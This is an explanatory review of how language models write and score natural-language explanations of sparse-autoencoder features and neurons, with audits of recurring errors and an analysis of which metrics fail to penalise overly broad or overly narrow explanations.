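# Systematic biases in language-model-written feature explanations

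## How does a language model write and score an explanation of a feature?

In automated interpretability, one language model describes in ordinary words what the internal parts of another model respond to. A person can study a few dozen parts by reading the texts that activate them, but Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained a tool that splits GPT-4's activity into 16 million parts. So a model writes the descriptions and usually grades them too, since nobody can check millions by hand. Both steps go wrong in ways that recur across studies, and most of those errors come from details of the procedure.

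### Tokens, neurons and features

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, each token has a vector, a long list of numbers that later layers use and change. A neuron is one entry in such a list, in the part of the layer called the feed-forward network. Its value at a given token is its activation. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) counts a neuron as active when that value is positive.

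Neurons would be the natural things to label if each stood for one thing. Often one neuron responds to several unrelated kinds of text, because models store more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo this. It is a small network that takes the vector x at one token and rewrites it in two steps:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

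x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The list z is far longer than x, and ReLU sets its negative entries to zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where the first term penalises differences between x and its copy x̂, and the second penalises large or numerous nonzero entries in z. Gao and colleagues dropped the second term and kept only the k largest entries. Each entry of z is a feature. In the SAEs with 131,000 features that EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has worked on, only a few dozen features are active at a typical token.

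The example from here on is a feature that is active on the token "stop" when "don't", "can't" or "won't" comes just before it. It activates in "the neighbours don't stop arguing", "I can't stop thinking about it" and "the rain won't stop", but stays at zero on "the bus stop by the school" and "please stop shouting". It is based on a neuron in GPT-2. According to the contribution notes to *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), Leo Gao found the neuron and was the first to notice that the machine-written explanations were too broad.

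### The 2023 method

The method began with work OpenAI published in May 2023, in which Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 explain all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model. According to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), the team ran 50,000 texts through GPT-2 and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most strongly. GPT-4 received these texts as a list of tokens, one per line with the neuron's activation beside it, and wrote a short explanation. Then, given only the explanation and some text, GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activation at each token. The score measured how closely the predictions matched the true activations.

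Most explanations scored poorly. OpenAI reported more than 1,000 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), a later audit of the explanations, put the number at about 1,700, which is still only about 0.6% of the total. OpenAI wrote that most of these well-explained neurons were not very interesting. It also acknowledged that the explanations covered only what a neuron responds to in the text. A neuron active on full stops, for example, might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or counting sentences.

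Later pipelines kept the loop but replaced nearly every part of it. They explain SAE features instead of neurons, mostly use cheaper models, and have added scores that take less compute. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports that most evaluations of SAE interpretability are still based on the explain-then-score design.

### The pipeline, step by step

Parkhamchuk and Payne, who tested EleutherAI's open-source library Delphi in detail, call it the current standard. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi's settings.

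Paulo and colleagues began by running 10 million tokens of a general text collection through the model, in stretches of 256 tokens, and recording where each feature was active and how strongly. Even with that much text, some features rarely or never activated, leaving few or no examples of them to choose from. For one SAE with 131,000 features, on Google's model Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features never activated and 30% did so no more than 200 times.

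For each feature, the pipeline then picks 40 snippets of 32 tokens each. The active token can be anywhere in the snippet. In the main setup, the snippets come from the whole range of activation strengths, not just the top. This choice greatly affects how narrow the explanation is.

Delphi then puts double angle brackets around the active tokens and lists their strengths after the snippet, so that the text stays readable. In the "stop" example, the explainer would see "I can't stop thinking about it" with brackets around "stop" but not around "can't", even though the feature's activation on "stop" depends on that word.

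The explainer, by default Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, gets all 40 snippets in one prompt. Under its instructions, it must concisely describe what the examples have in common, must not give a list of alternatives, and may ignore examples that seem uninformative. For one real feature, active in phrases such as "will return to", "circle back" and "were forced to retreat", the explanation began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change" and later mentioned returns and reversals. This method costs about $200 per million features.

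Finally, the pipeline gives the scorer the explanation and snippets that the explainer did not receive. In their main comparisons, Paulo and colleagues used 100 snippets on which the feature is active, ten from each tenth of the activation range, and 100 on which it is inactive.

Other teams vary this method. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the explainer sees up to ten of the strongest snippets plus five from each quarter of the activation range, and two models from different companies explain features and test each other's explanations. The pipeline in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) limits the description to 20 words and marks only tokens above 10% of the feature's maximum activation. Delphi's documentation, EleutherAI's *Automated Interpretability*, now describes an explainer that also sees hard negatives, which are snippets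 that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) change the method more in *SAEExplainer*. They feed the feature's own vector into the explainer and train it on whether its explanations lead to texts that activate the feature.

### Four scores

The oldest is the simulation score. The scorer sees the explanation and a text without marks, and predicts a number for every token. With a for the true activations, p for the predicted ones and ā and p̄ for their means, the score is the Pearson correlation

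r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²)

with the sums running over all tokens of all snippets together, as Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, sets out. A score of 1 means a perfect match up to scale, and 0 means no linear relation. Scale does not matter: a scorer that predicts exactly half the true activation everywhere still gets 1. The 2023 scores rested on ten snippets per neuron, five from the top of the range and five drawn at random, according to Huang and colleagues.

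Paulo and colleagues estimate that even the more efficient form of simulation takes about 105,000 input tokens for 100 snippets, compared with 17,000 for detection. They also object to simulation in principle, because an SAE feature is inactive almost everywhere. Most of what there is to predict is therefore whether the feature is on or off, and a yes-or-no question tests that directly.

The detection score measures how well a scorer can use the explanation to tell which snippets activate the feature. The scorer sees the explanation and five snippets at a time, with no tokens marked, and labels each snippet 1 (activating) or 0 (non-activating). It doesn't have to identify the token responsible. The usual summary is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of activating snippets it accepts and the share of non-activating snippets it rejects, so guessing gives 0.5. It is less clear how loosely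 the scorer may read the explanation. Delphi's detection prompt includes a worked example with the explanation "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The model answer accepts a snippet about a tackle and a guard and rejects one about a defensive end, although neither mentions a tight end.

Fuzzing tests an explanation on individual tokens. The scorer sees snippets with some tokens marked, sometimes the right ones and sometimes the wrong ones, and judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. If the explanation is "the word 'stop'", the scorer should accept "I can't stop thinking about it" when "stop" is marked and reject it when "thinking" is marked. EleutherAI's first version of fuzzing, from July 2024, put the wrong marks on inactive tokens in activating snippets. The stored runs that Chen examined put them in snippets where the feature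 was not active at all. Both are called fuzzing, but the second is a different test because the scorer can sometimes reject the snippet on its topic alone.

To compute a generation score, a model reads the explanation and writes new texts to fit it, and researchers feed these to the original model to see whether the feature responds. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2023) used an early form of this score in *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models*. They generated ten sentences related to the explanation and ten unrelated ones, then divided the difference in mean response by the standard deviation of the response over ordinary text. EleutherAI counted how many of ten generated texts activated the feature.

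He and colleagues give an example of what this test can detect. The feature concerns the programming language Dart, and its highest recorded activation was about 81. Given an explanation that named Dart and its core library, a model wrote a sentence that raised the activation to 135.5. The explanation on Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their labels, refers to "coding syntax and elements related to web development". Given that explanation, the model wrote a sentence about an HTML template, and the activation was 0. They chose the example to show their own method at its best. The Neuronpedia explanation isn't false, but it is far too broad for a writer to work out which text would activate the feature.

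### What a correct explanation would be

All four scores are substitutes for a simpler standard. Huang and colleagues treat an explanation as a claim about a set of inputs, namely that the unit is active on all and only the inputs that fit the explanation. Gao and colleagues ask for the same thing when they look for explanations that are both necessary and sufficient. An explanation can fall short of this in two directions, and each has its own measure:

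precision = (inputs that fit the explanation and activate the feature) / (inputs that fit the explanation)

recall = (inputs that fit the explanation and activate the feature) / (inputs that activate the feature)

EleutherAI used the "stop" feature to show the difference between precision and recall. The explanation "the word 'stop'" fits every activating text, so recall is high, but it also fits texts about bus stops and shouted orders that don't activate the feature, so precision is low. The explanation "'stop' after 'don't'" fits only texts that activate the feature, but it misses those with "can't" and "won't", so recall is low. An explanation can also have both low precision and low recall. Huang and colleagues tested a GPT-2 neuron that GPT-4 had explained as "days of the week". It was active on "Wednesday", inactive on a sentence with "Thursday", and active on a sentence about Philadelphia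 and the Declaration of Independence.

Applying the standard still requires someone to decide what fits an explanation and what counts as active. Huang and colleagues took "years between 2000 and 2003" to include 2003, and remarked that explanations often need explanations of their own. They counted any activation above zero as active. Gao and colleagues cut texts down to the shortest piece that still activates a feature, and required that piece to keep at least half the original activation strength. A feature that responds weakly to many things and strongly to one will look quite different under the two rules.

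### Bias and random error

Some explanations are wrong because of which snippets happened to be drawn. If all 40 snippets for the "stop" feature contained "don't", the explainer would have no evidence that the feature also responds to "can't". Another draw might fix the error. Chance also affects the scores. Van der Ben and colleagues found that drawing new snippets from the same corpus can almost entirely change which features rank highest. Chance errors make some explanations too broad and others too narrow, so they largely cancel when averaged over thousands of features.

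A systematic bias is a tendency to err in the same direction across many features. Suppose an explainer is given a hundred features like the "stop" one, each tied to a word in a particular setting, and for seventy of them it names only the word. Drawing new snippets would not help, because the setting was already present in every original snippet. Adding more features would only make the bias easier to measure. The seventy explanations can all score well if the scorer interprets explanations with the same bias, or if it is given no snippets in which the word appears outside its setting. Distinguishing such a bias from bad luck requires sorting the wrong explanations by the direction of their error and counting how many fall in each direction.

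## Which errors recur, and how often have they been counted?

Few studies sort wrong explanations by the direction of the error. Most report an average score, and the few that examine explanations individually each use their own categories. But the same mistakes recur under different names, and all of them have examples among real features.

### The recurring errors

One mistake is to name words when the feature tracks an idea. Delphi explained a feature of Google's Gemma 2 2B as "The phrase 'so far'", but human researchers who investigated it for Parkhamchuk and Payne said it was also active in "thus far" and "to date". All three phrases mean roughly "up to now".

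An explanation can also be too broad. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that responds to the idiom "under one's belt". Its explanation was "belt", which also covers trouser belts, seat belts and asteroid belts.

The opposite mistake is to be too specific. One example comes from *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels*, an essay about 40 features of Gemma 3 27B. The explainer received the five strongest snippets for one feature and wrote about the word "Redbubble" and function words in guides to that online shop. The top three snippets discuss making money on Redbubble, but the fourth looks like the questions page of a honey shop, the seventh is a software release note, and the eighth is an article about an Indian bandit.

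Sometimes an explanation identifies the active word correctly but misses how the activation depends on context, position, or the upcoming output. Parkhamchuk and Payne found that a feature active on "video" responded to recorded evidence, not to videos in general. For another feature, Delphi listed tokens exhaustively and missed a pattern involving paragraph breaks. For a third, Delphi described the input patterns, while a human researcher concluded that the feature anticipates a next token related to applications.

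Finally, some explanations are plainly false. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) describes a feature that is active on phrases like "rather than" and "not". Neuronpedia's explanation for it was "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes".

The opposite of the lexical error is an explanation that is more abstract than the feature. To avoid this error, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) requires a reasoning feature to stay inactive on text that contains words such as "therefore" but no reasoning. A feature that is active on every "therefore" would fail this test, even if its strongest examples all came from careful arguments.

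### The errors as relations between two sets

Most errors in this catalogue can be described by comparing the set of inputs that fit the explanation (E) with the set of inputs that activate the feature (F). If the explanation is correct, the two sets are equal. An explanation is too broad if E contains all of F plus other inputs, too specific if E is only part of F, and false if E and F barely overlap. Explanations that ignore context or position are too broad. For example, "the word 'stop'" is too broad if the feature doesn't activate on mentions of bus stops.

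A lexical explanation is usually both too specific and too broad, because people can express the same idea in other words and can use the same word to mean something else. For example, the explanation "the phrase 'so far'" is too specific because it leaves out "to date", and it is also too broad if the feature is inactive in "we had never driven so far".

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows how to calculate scores from these sets, using a toy example of six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on pets (the dogs and the cat). The paper compares four explanations by recall, precision and intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of inputs in both E and F divided by the number in at least one of them.

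| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Pet" has the same recall as "animal" and the same precision as "dog", so neither measure alone identifies it as the right explanation. IoU does, but it doesn't show whether a wrong explanation is too broad, too narrow or both. For instance, "dog or bear" covers three images, two of which activate the neuron. Its precision and recall are both 0.67, and its IoU is 2/4 = 0.5. "Animal" has the same IoU but is only too broad, whereas "dog or bear" both includes an image that doesn't activate the neuron and misses one that does. An audit for bias therefore has to report precision and recall separately.

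Output features fit this scheme less well. A description could exactly match the set of inputs that activate such a feature without mentioning the feature's effect on the model's output. Oikarinen and colleagues limit their framework to explanations of what activates a unit. Finding the effect on output requires looking at the tokens the feature promotes, or changing its activation and checking what the model generates.

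The categories also overlap. The explanation "belt" interprets an idiom lexically, is too broad, and ignores the context. An auditor could record this one mistake under any of the three categories, so the count for each category depends on which one the auditor chooses.

### Fifty explanations checked by hand

The most direct count comes from Parkhamchuk and Payne's autumn 2025 project in the Supervised Program for Alignment Research, a mentoring programme. They took the first 50 features of an SAE with about 16,000 features, trained on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. Claude Haiku 4.5, run through Delphi, wrote one explanation of each feature, and a person wrote another for comparison.

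They had five criteria. An explanation had to:

- account for most of the feature's activations;
- fit into one or two brief sentences;
- take edge cases and weaker activations into account;
- have a clear scope with definite boundaries;
- state the feature's effect on the output, where there is a clear one.

Missing any one of these counted as a failure, and 19 of the 50 explanations (38%) failed. Seven lacked sensitivity, seven described the inputs of output features, two were false, and three were unclear or too long.

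The two false explanations both concern fairly simple patterns. One feature was active on tokens ending in "u", and Delphi explained it as detecting "short substrings". Another responded to nouns related to television, and Delphi attributed the activation to the preposition "on". One of the unclear explanations was 89 words long and listed days of the week and markers of time ranges. The human version, at 14 words, was that the feature responds to information about time in formal announcements of events.

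The 38% depends heavily on the criteria. The three unclear explanations were technically correct, so a scorer might do well with them. The explanations of the seven output features failed because they left out what the feature does, though some may have described the inputs accurately. The remaining nine explanations, or 18%, were wrong about what activates the feature. The 18% is the more relevant figure for someone who only wants to know which texts activate a feature, and the 38% for someone who plans to steer the model with it.

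The sensitivity category combines explanations that are too broad with those that are too specific. Parkhamchuk and Payne do not give separate numbers for the two, so their audit cannot show whether Delphi errs more often in one direction. It does show a consistent bias on output features, where all seven erroneous explanations describe the input and leave out the output.

The sample is also small. If the first 50 features can be treated as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 52% for the failure rate and about 1% to 13% for the rate of false explanations. All 50 features come from one layer of one SAE, and one model wrote all the explanations. The post reports no measure of agreement between judges, which matters for a criterion like "clear scope".

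### A hundred disagreements

Li and colleagues came across poor explanations while testing a Llama 3.1 8B model they had trained to describe its own features, using Neuronpedia's explanations as the target answers. For 1,550 features held out from training, GPT-4.1 mini rated the similarity between the new explanation and Neuronpedia's from 0 to 1. The team then examined 100 outputs rated 0 by hand to look for the reason.

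In 43.5% of these cases they blamed the original explanation. Another 27% were real mistakes by the trained model, and 18% involved features active on fewer than one token in 100,000, which leaves very few examples to learn from. In the remaining 11%, the rating was wrong and the two explanations agreed well enough. (A hundred cases can only give 43.5% if some of them count half towards one category and half towards another.)

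The 43.5% rate of poor explanations comes from a sample containing only cases where two explanations were unrelated. Poor explanations are probably more common in such cases, so the rate can't be generalized to all of Neuronpedia.

This method can have exposed poor explanations for at most roughly 10% of the features. The trained model's average rating was about 0.76, so at most 24% of its outputs can have received a 0, and the poor explanations behind those zeros would cover about 10% of the features (0.435 × 0.24). There may be many more that the method cannot find, because the trained model learned from Neuronpedia's explanations and could have learned their faults too. When it repeats a poor explanation, the rating is high because the two agree.

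The 43.5% includes explanations that partly fit the examples, which Li and colleagues call noisy or ambiguous, as well as explanations that are completely wrong.

### Other ways of dividing up the failures

FADE does not sort explanations into categories. Puri and colleagues compute four scores for each feature and read the kind of failure from the combination. Clarity is a generation score with ordinary text for comparison. Responsiveness makes the same comparison on natural texts, after a model has rated which of them express the concept. Both use the formula

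G = |2 · P(a_c > a_n) − 1|

where a_c is the activation on a text with the concept and a_n the activation on a text without it. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none. Purity measures whether strong activations occur only with the concept, and faithfulness whether changing the feature's activation makes the model write about the concept more often.

The "belt" feature has low clarity but high responsiveness and purity. A writer given only the word "belt" will rarely produce the idiom that activates the feature, but the strongest activations in natural text all contain "belt". A feature that reacts to "each" and also to many unrelated words has low clarity and low purity. Where the explanation captures the main concept but purity is low, Puri and colleagues conclude that the feature has several meanings. That explanation is too specific because it leaves out the other meanings,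 though the fault may lie with the feature. Their fourth example, an explanation they call too broad, has low responsiveness and low purity. "Belt" is also too broad but scores high on both, probably because belts of any kind are rare in ordinary text and so seldom lower its scores.

FADE gives no error counts because Puri and colleagues set no threshold below which an explanation has failed. They report averages over 1,000 randomly chosen features. For Neuronpedia's explanations of a Gemma 2 2B SAE with 16,000 features, the averages were 0.43 for clarity, 0.67 for responsiveness and 0.60 for purity. They also noticed a cluster of SAE features whose explanations, as in the "belt" case, come close to the concept but are too imprecise to produce texts that activate the features.

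A much larger audit, *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), followed in November 2026. Three interpretability researchers assessed all 16,384 features of an SAE on Gemma 2 9B, with explanations of each feature from three different models. They used five categories: well explained, missed syntax (the explanations omit a surface pattern such as a shared prefix), missed context (they omit a shared topic, domain or tone), noisy activation (the examples have no coherent pattern) and incoherent splitting (two features divide one concept arbitrarily).

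The experts each spent about two hours and gave a final category to 88, 85 and 106 of the 16,384 features by hand. A classifier trained on their decisions sorted the rest. By this count, 45% to 51% of features were well explained. Noisy activation, a fault of the SAE, accounted for 43% to 46%. Missed syntax and missed context, the two faults of the explainer, together accounted for only 5% to 9%.

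Those last figures are unreliable. For missed syntax the three totals were 70, 1,187 and 820 features, and for missed context 731, 243 and 590. The classifier had learned each category from two to six examples. Kim and colleagues checked the results against a reference set of 233 features, which one of them had labelled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. On a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare categories equal weight, the experts' decisions scored 0.60 to 0.65 and the classifier's 0.23 to 0.29. In the reference set, 16 features had missed syntax and 11 missed context, together about 12%. That 12% isn't a rate for the whole SAE, because the system deliberately gave the experts many ambiguous features. One expert remarked that surface patterns were easier to overlook than patterns of meaning, so people may undercount missed syntax for the same reason that models miss syntax.

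Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, is one of the few to give evidence on the direction of the errors. Karne took features of Gemma 3 27B that were active on a sentence in both English and Russian, checked whether they were also active on its Serbian translation, and inspected 60 cases in which they were not. The explanation fitted the feature's strongest examples at least partly in 92% of these cases, but the concept it named was present in the Serbian sentence in only 58%.

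Both parts of that split point to an error. When the concept was present, the explanation was too broad, because the feature responds to that concept in only some languages. In the 42% of cases where the concept was absent, the explanation was too specific, because the feature had also been active on English and Russian sentences that did not fit it. Karne was the only judge, and the sample, like that of Li and colleagues, contains only failures.

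Another error can be found only by comparing features. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, looked for features with identical explanations and found that 82.1% of 722 features shared theirs with at least one other. The explanation "plural nouns" was used for 101 features. If two features with the same explanation are active on different inputs, the explanation must be inexact for at least one of them. Notes attached to some of the 101 features add details such as "algebra contexts" or "scientific contexts", which suggests that the shared explanation is too broad. People wrote these explanations. McCann expects model-written explanations to be shared at least as often, but did not test this.

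### Why the counts do not add up to a rate

| Audit | What it examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parkhamchuk and Payne | First 50 features of one SAE | Explanations that fail any of five criteria | 38% |
| Li and colleagues | 100 outputs unrelated to the existing explanation | Cases where the existing explanation was poor | 43.5% |
| Kim and colleagues | 16,384 features, most sorted by a classifier | Explanations that miss a surface or contextual pattern | 5–9% |
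| Karne | 60 cases where a feature missed a Serbian sentence | Sentences without the named concept | 42% |
| McCann | 722 features with human-written explanations | Features that share an explanation | 82.1% |

The 38% and the 5–9% differ mostly because the two audits use different definitions. Parkhamchuk and Payne have no category for noisy features, so the explanation of a feature with no clear pattern either passes or fails for some other reason. Kim and colleagues have no category for output features, and they acknowledge that they may have counted some of these under noisy activation. The same feature could therefore count against the explainer in one audit and against the SAE in the other. Neither audit separately counts explanations that are too broad.

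The same term can mean different things in different papers. FADE treats the feature as a detector of the concept, so "precision" in its purity score means the share of activating texts that contain the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues call that share recall. Human raters also assess different things in different papers. The survey by Feldhus and Kopf lists correctness, readability, plausibility, and whether a feature has one meaning or several.

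Agreeing on definitions would not remove all the differences between counts. Kim and colleagues' three experts had the same features, instructions and 30-minute tutorial, but after the classifier had extended their decisions, the highest total for missed syntax was 17 times the lowest.

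## Which scores punish a broad explanation, and which a narrow one?

Hand audits take hours of expert time, so most projects judge explanations by an automatic score. Every common score penalizes either overly broad or overly narrow explanations more heavily. A team that picks explanations by detection score will tend to choose broad ones, while a team that picks by generation score will tend to choose narrow ones, even if the same explainer wrote all the candidates.

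### The "stop" feature in numbers

The "stop" feature can serve as a test case, with invented numbers. Suppose a corpus has 100,000 snippets, of which 1,000 contain "stop". The feature is active in 100 of those 1,000: 60 with "don't stop", 25 with "can't stop" and 15 with "won't stop".

The broad explanation, "the word 'stop'", fits all 1,000 snippets, so its recall is 1 and its precision is 100/1,000 = 0.1. The narrow explanation, "'stop' after 'don't'", fits only the 60 snippets with "don't stop", so its recall is 0.6 and its precision is 1.

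The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The score is 0.18 for the broad explanation and 0.75 for the narrow one. That seems fair, since the broad explanation is wrong about 900 snippets and the narrow one about 40.

Detection scoring reverses this ranking. Suppose the scorer gets 100 activating snippets and 100 random non-activating ones, reads the explanation literally and makes no mistakes. Given "the word 'stop'", it accepts all 100 activating snippets. Only 900 of the 99,900 non-activating snippets contain "stop", so a random sample of 100 contains 0.9 of them on average, and the expected balanced accuracy is about 0.995. About 40% of samples contain none, so the broad explanation gets a perfect score on those. Given "'stop' after 'don't'", the scorer accepts 60 of the activating snippets and rejects all the non-activating ones,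 for a balanced accuracy of 0.80.

A generation score, measured as the share of written texts that activate the feature, equals precision if those texts resemble the corpus. The narrow explanation then scores 1 and the broad one 0.1. But the correct explanation, which names all three contractions, would also score 1, so the score doesn't distinguish it from the narrow one. The written texts might not resemble the corpus, though. EleutherAI notes that a writer who knows only "the word 'stop'" might write only sentences with "don't", in which case the broad explanation would also score well.

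| Measure | "the word 'stop'" | "'stop' after 'don't'" |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.6 |
| Precision | 0.1 | 1 |
| F1 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| IoU | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Correlation over all snippets | 0.31 | 0.77 |
| Detection | 0.995 | 0.80 |
| Generation | 0.1 | 1 |

(The correlation treats the feature as simply on or off.)

### Two tests for a metric

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a general test. Their framework covers 19 published evaluation methods and describes each one using two lists of numbers, with one entry per input. The activation vector a records how strongly the unit responds to each input. The concept vector c records whether the explanation fits each input, as 1 or 0 or as the share of raters who think it fits. A metric is a function s(a, c).

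Both tests take a correct explanation and damage its concept vector. The missing-labels test makes the explanation too narrow by deleting about half of its labels:

c⁻ᵢ = cᵢ with probability 1/2, otherwise 0

The extra-labels test makes it too broad by adding about as many wrong labels as there are right ones:

c⁺ᵢ = 1 if cᵢ = 1; otherwise 1 with probability ‖c‖₁ / (n − ‖c‖₁)

Here n is the number of inputs and ‖c‖₁ the number that the explanation fits. For each unit k, the result is the average change in the score:

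Δs(k) = E[s(a, c±) − s(a, c)]

The score should fall in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled every metric to run from 0 to 1. A metric passes if its score falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of units.

They used real units from eight settings, six with image models and two with the final layer of GPT-2, where each neuron predicts one known token. They also simulated ideal neurons that match a concept exactly, with the concept appearing at five frequencies, from about half of all inputs to 1 in 10,000. In the table, the first number in each pair is the percentage of real units for which the score fell, and the second is the same percentage for ideal neurons. "Inverse" means that a and c swap roles.

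| Metric | What it measures | Missing labels | Extra labels | Fails to punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Pearson correlation over a uniform sample | 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 | – |
| Cosine | Cosine of the angle between a and c | 99 / 100 | 99 / 100 | – |
| AUPRC | Area under the curve of precision against recall | 96 / 100 | 99 / 100 | – |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 94 / 100 | 100 / 100 | – |
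| IoU | Overlap divided by union | 94 / 100 | 100 / 100 | – |
| Recall | Share of active inputs that fit | 99 / 100 | 0 / 0 | Breadth |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean of the success rates on active and inactive inputs | 99 / 100 | 54 / 60 | Breadth |
| AUC | Chance that an active input fits better than an inactive one | 95 / 100 | 59 / 60 | Breadth |
| Correlation, top-and-random | Pearson correlation, half of the sample from the strongest activations | 88 / 100 | 60 / 44 | Breadth |
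| Spearman, top-and-random | The same with ranks | 80 / 100 | 60 / 20 | Breadth |
| Precision | Share of fitting inputs that are active | 46 / 0 | 100 / 100 | Narrowness |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy with roles swapped | 64 / 60 | 100 / 100 | Narrowness |
| Inverse AUC | Chance that a fitting input activates more than a non-fitting one | 53 / 60 | 100 / 100 | Narrowness |
| Mean activation difference | Mean activation on fitting inputs minus the mean on the rest | 60 / 60 | 99 / 100 | Narrowness |
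| Accuracy | Share of inputs on which a and c agree | 24 / 60 | 70 / 70 | Both |
| Spearman correlation | Correlation of ranks over a uniform sample | 64 / 67 | 49 / 44 | Both |
| WPMI | Fit on active inputs, less a penalty for common concepts | 96 / 100 | 59 / 100 | Unclear |
| Inverse AUPRC | AUPRC with roles swapped | 99 / 100 | 96 / 89.5 | Unclear |

The two top-and-random correlations also score below 90% on missing labels for real units, but they detect the missing labels in every ideal neuron, and their larger failure is on breadth. The 46% for precision is close to chance because deleting labels at random leaves precision unchanged on average, so it drops for about half of the units and rises for the others.

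Plain accuracy fails because nearly every input is an easy negative. In the "stop" corpus, an explanation that fits nothing agrees with the feature on 99.9% of snippets, while "the word 'stop'" agrees on only 99.1%.

### Why rare features cause the failures

Suppose that an ideal neuron is active on a share γ of the n inputs. The extra-labels test then adds γn false positives, and the damage to the score depends on what the metric divides them by. Precision divides by the number of inputs that fit the explanation, which is now 2γn, so it falls by half however rare the feature is. Balanced accuracy divides by the number of inactive inputs, (1 − γ)n, so for a rare feature the false positives almost vanish. Oikarinen and colleagues derive these changes:

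| Metric | Half the labels missing | Labels doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | −1/2 | 0 |
| Precision | 0 | −1/2 |
| F1 | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| IoU | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Accuracy | −γ/2 | −γ |
| Balanced accuracy | −1/4 | −γ / (2(1 − γ)) |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | −γ / (2(2 − γ)) | −1/4 |

Doubling the labels lowers balanced accuracy by 0.056 when γ is 0.1, but by only 0.0005 when γ is 0.001. The same effect produces the many 60s in the larger table, which mean that the metric passed at the three higher frequencies and failed at the two lowest.

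Real units behave the same way. Extra labels lowered balanced accuracy for all units in a dataset of bird photographs where every concept appears in at least 5% of the images. They lowered it for fewer than 10% of the GPT-2 neurons.

None of the eight settings used SAE features, which are even rarer. Paulo and colleagues put the share of contexts that activate each feature at less than 0.01%. At that frequency, an explanation that covers a hundred times as many texts as the feature responds to has a precision of 0.01 but loses only about 0.005 in balanced accuracy.

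Correlation passes because false positives and false negatives both lower it. For a rare feature that is either on or off, it is approximately √(precision × recall). In the "stop" example, this formula gives 0.32 and 0.77, almost the same as the exact values.

### Real categories instead of random labels

The tests add and remove labels at random, but a real explanation that is too broad usually covers related things, such as all dogs when the unit responds to one breed. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the extra-labels test on 1,000 units of an image classifier, each tied to one class. Instead of random labels, they used the smallest category containing that class in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from specific to general.

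The team describes the results as essentially identical. No metric changed from pass to fail or back on this test, but several figures changed a lot. Balanced accuracy now fell for 64.5% of units instead of 0%, AUC for 52% instead of 17%, and top-and-random correlation for 70% instead of 47%. One likely reason is that real categories are often more than twice the size of a single class. When the team tripled the labels at random instead of doubling them, in a slightly larger set of units, the figure for balanced accuracy rose from 24% to 64%. So balanced accuracy does often fall when an explanation is far too broad, but the test counts falls as small as 0.001, which nobody would notice in practice.

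A reliable metric must pass both tests, but a metric can pass both and still be unreliable. Cosine similarity passes, yet it depends on a unit's average activation, which is unrelated to what the unit detects. Oikarinen and colleagues showed this by measuring how reliably each metric ranks correct explanations above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When they added 1 to every activation of a set of units, cosine similarity's score fell from 0.90 to 0.04, and no other metric's score changed.

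In the same comparison without the added constant, correlation averaged 0.88 over ten settings, F1 0.81, balanced accuracy 0.80 and top-and-random correlation 0.66. Balanced accuracy does nearly as well as F1 here, probably because most of the incorrect candidates name something unrelated, and a score can rule out "lorry" even if it gives "animal" and "pet" the same rating.

Neither test covers explanations that are both too broad and too narrow, as most lexical explanations are. By the same arithmetic, both faults would lower F1, but balanced accuracy would fall mainly because the explanation misses activating texts.

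### A biased sample can spoil a good metric

The simulation score is a Pearson correlation, which passes both tests on a uniform sample. But neurons activate rarely, so a small uniform sample contains few activations or none. Atkinson and Feucht give this as one reason OpenAI also reported top-and-random scores. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that the practice introduces bias and describe it as a way to reduce variance with little compute.

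Oikarinen and colleagues measured the bias in top-and-random correlation, which they computed on 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones. For ideal neurons active on 1% of inputs, doubling the number of positive labels lowered the ordinary correlation by 0.148 and the top-and-random correlation by 0.003. For neurons active on 0.01% of inputs, the drops were 0.146 and less than 0.0001.

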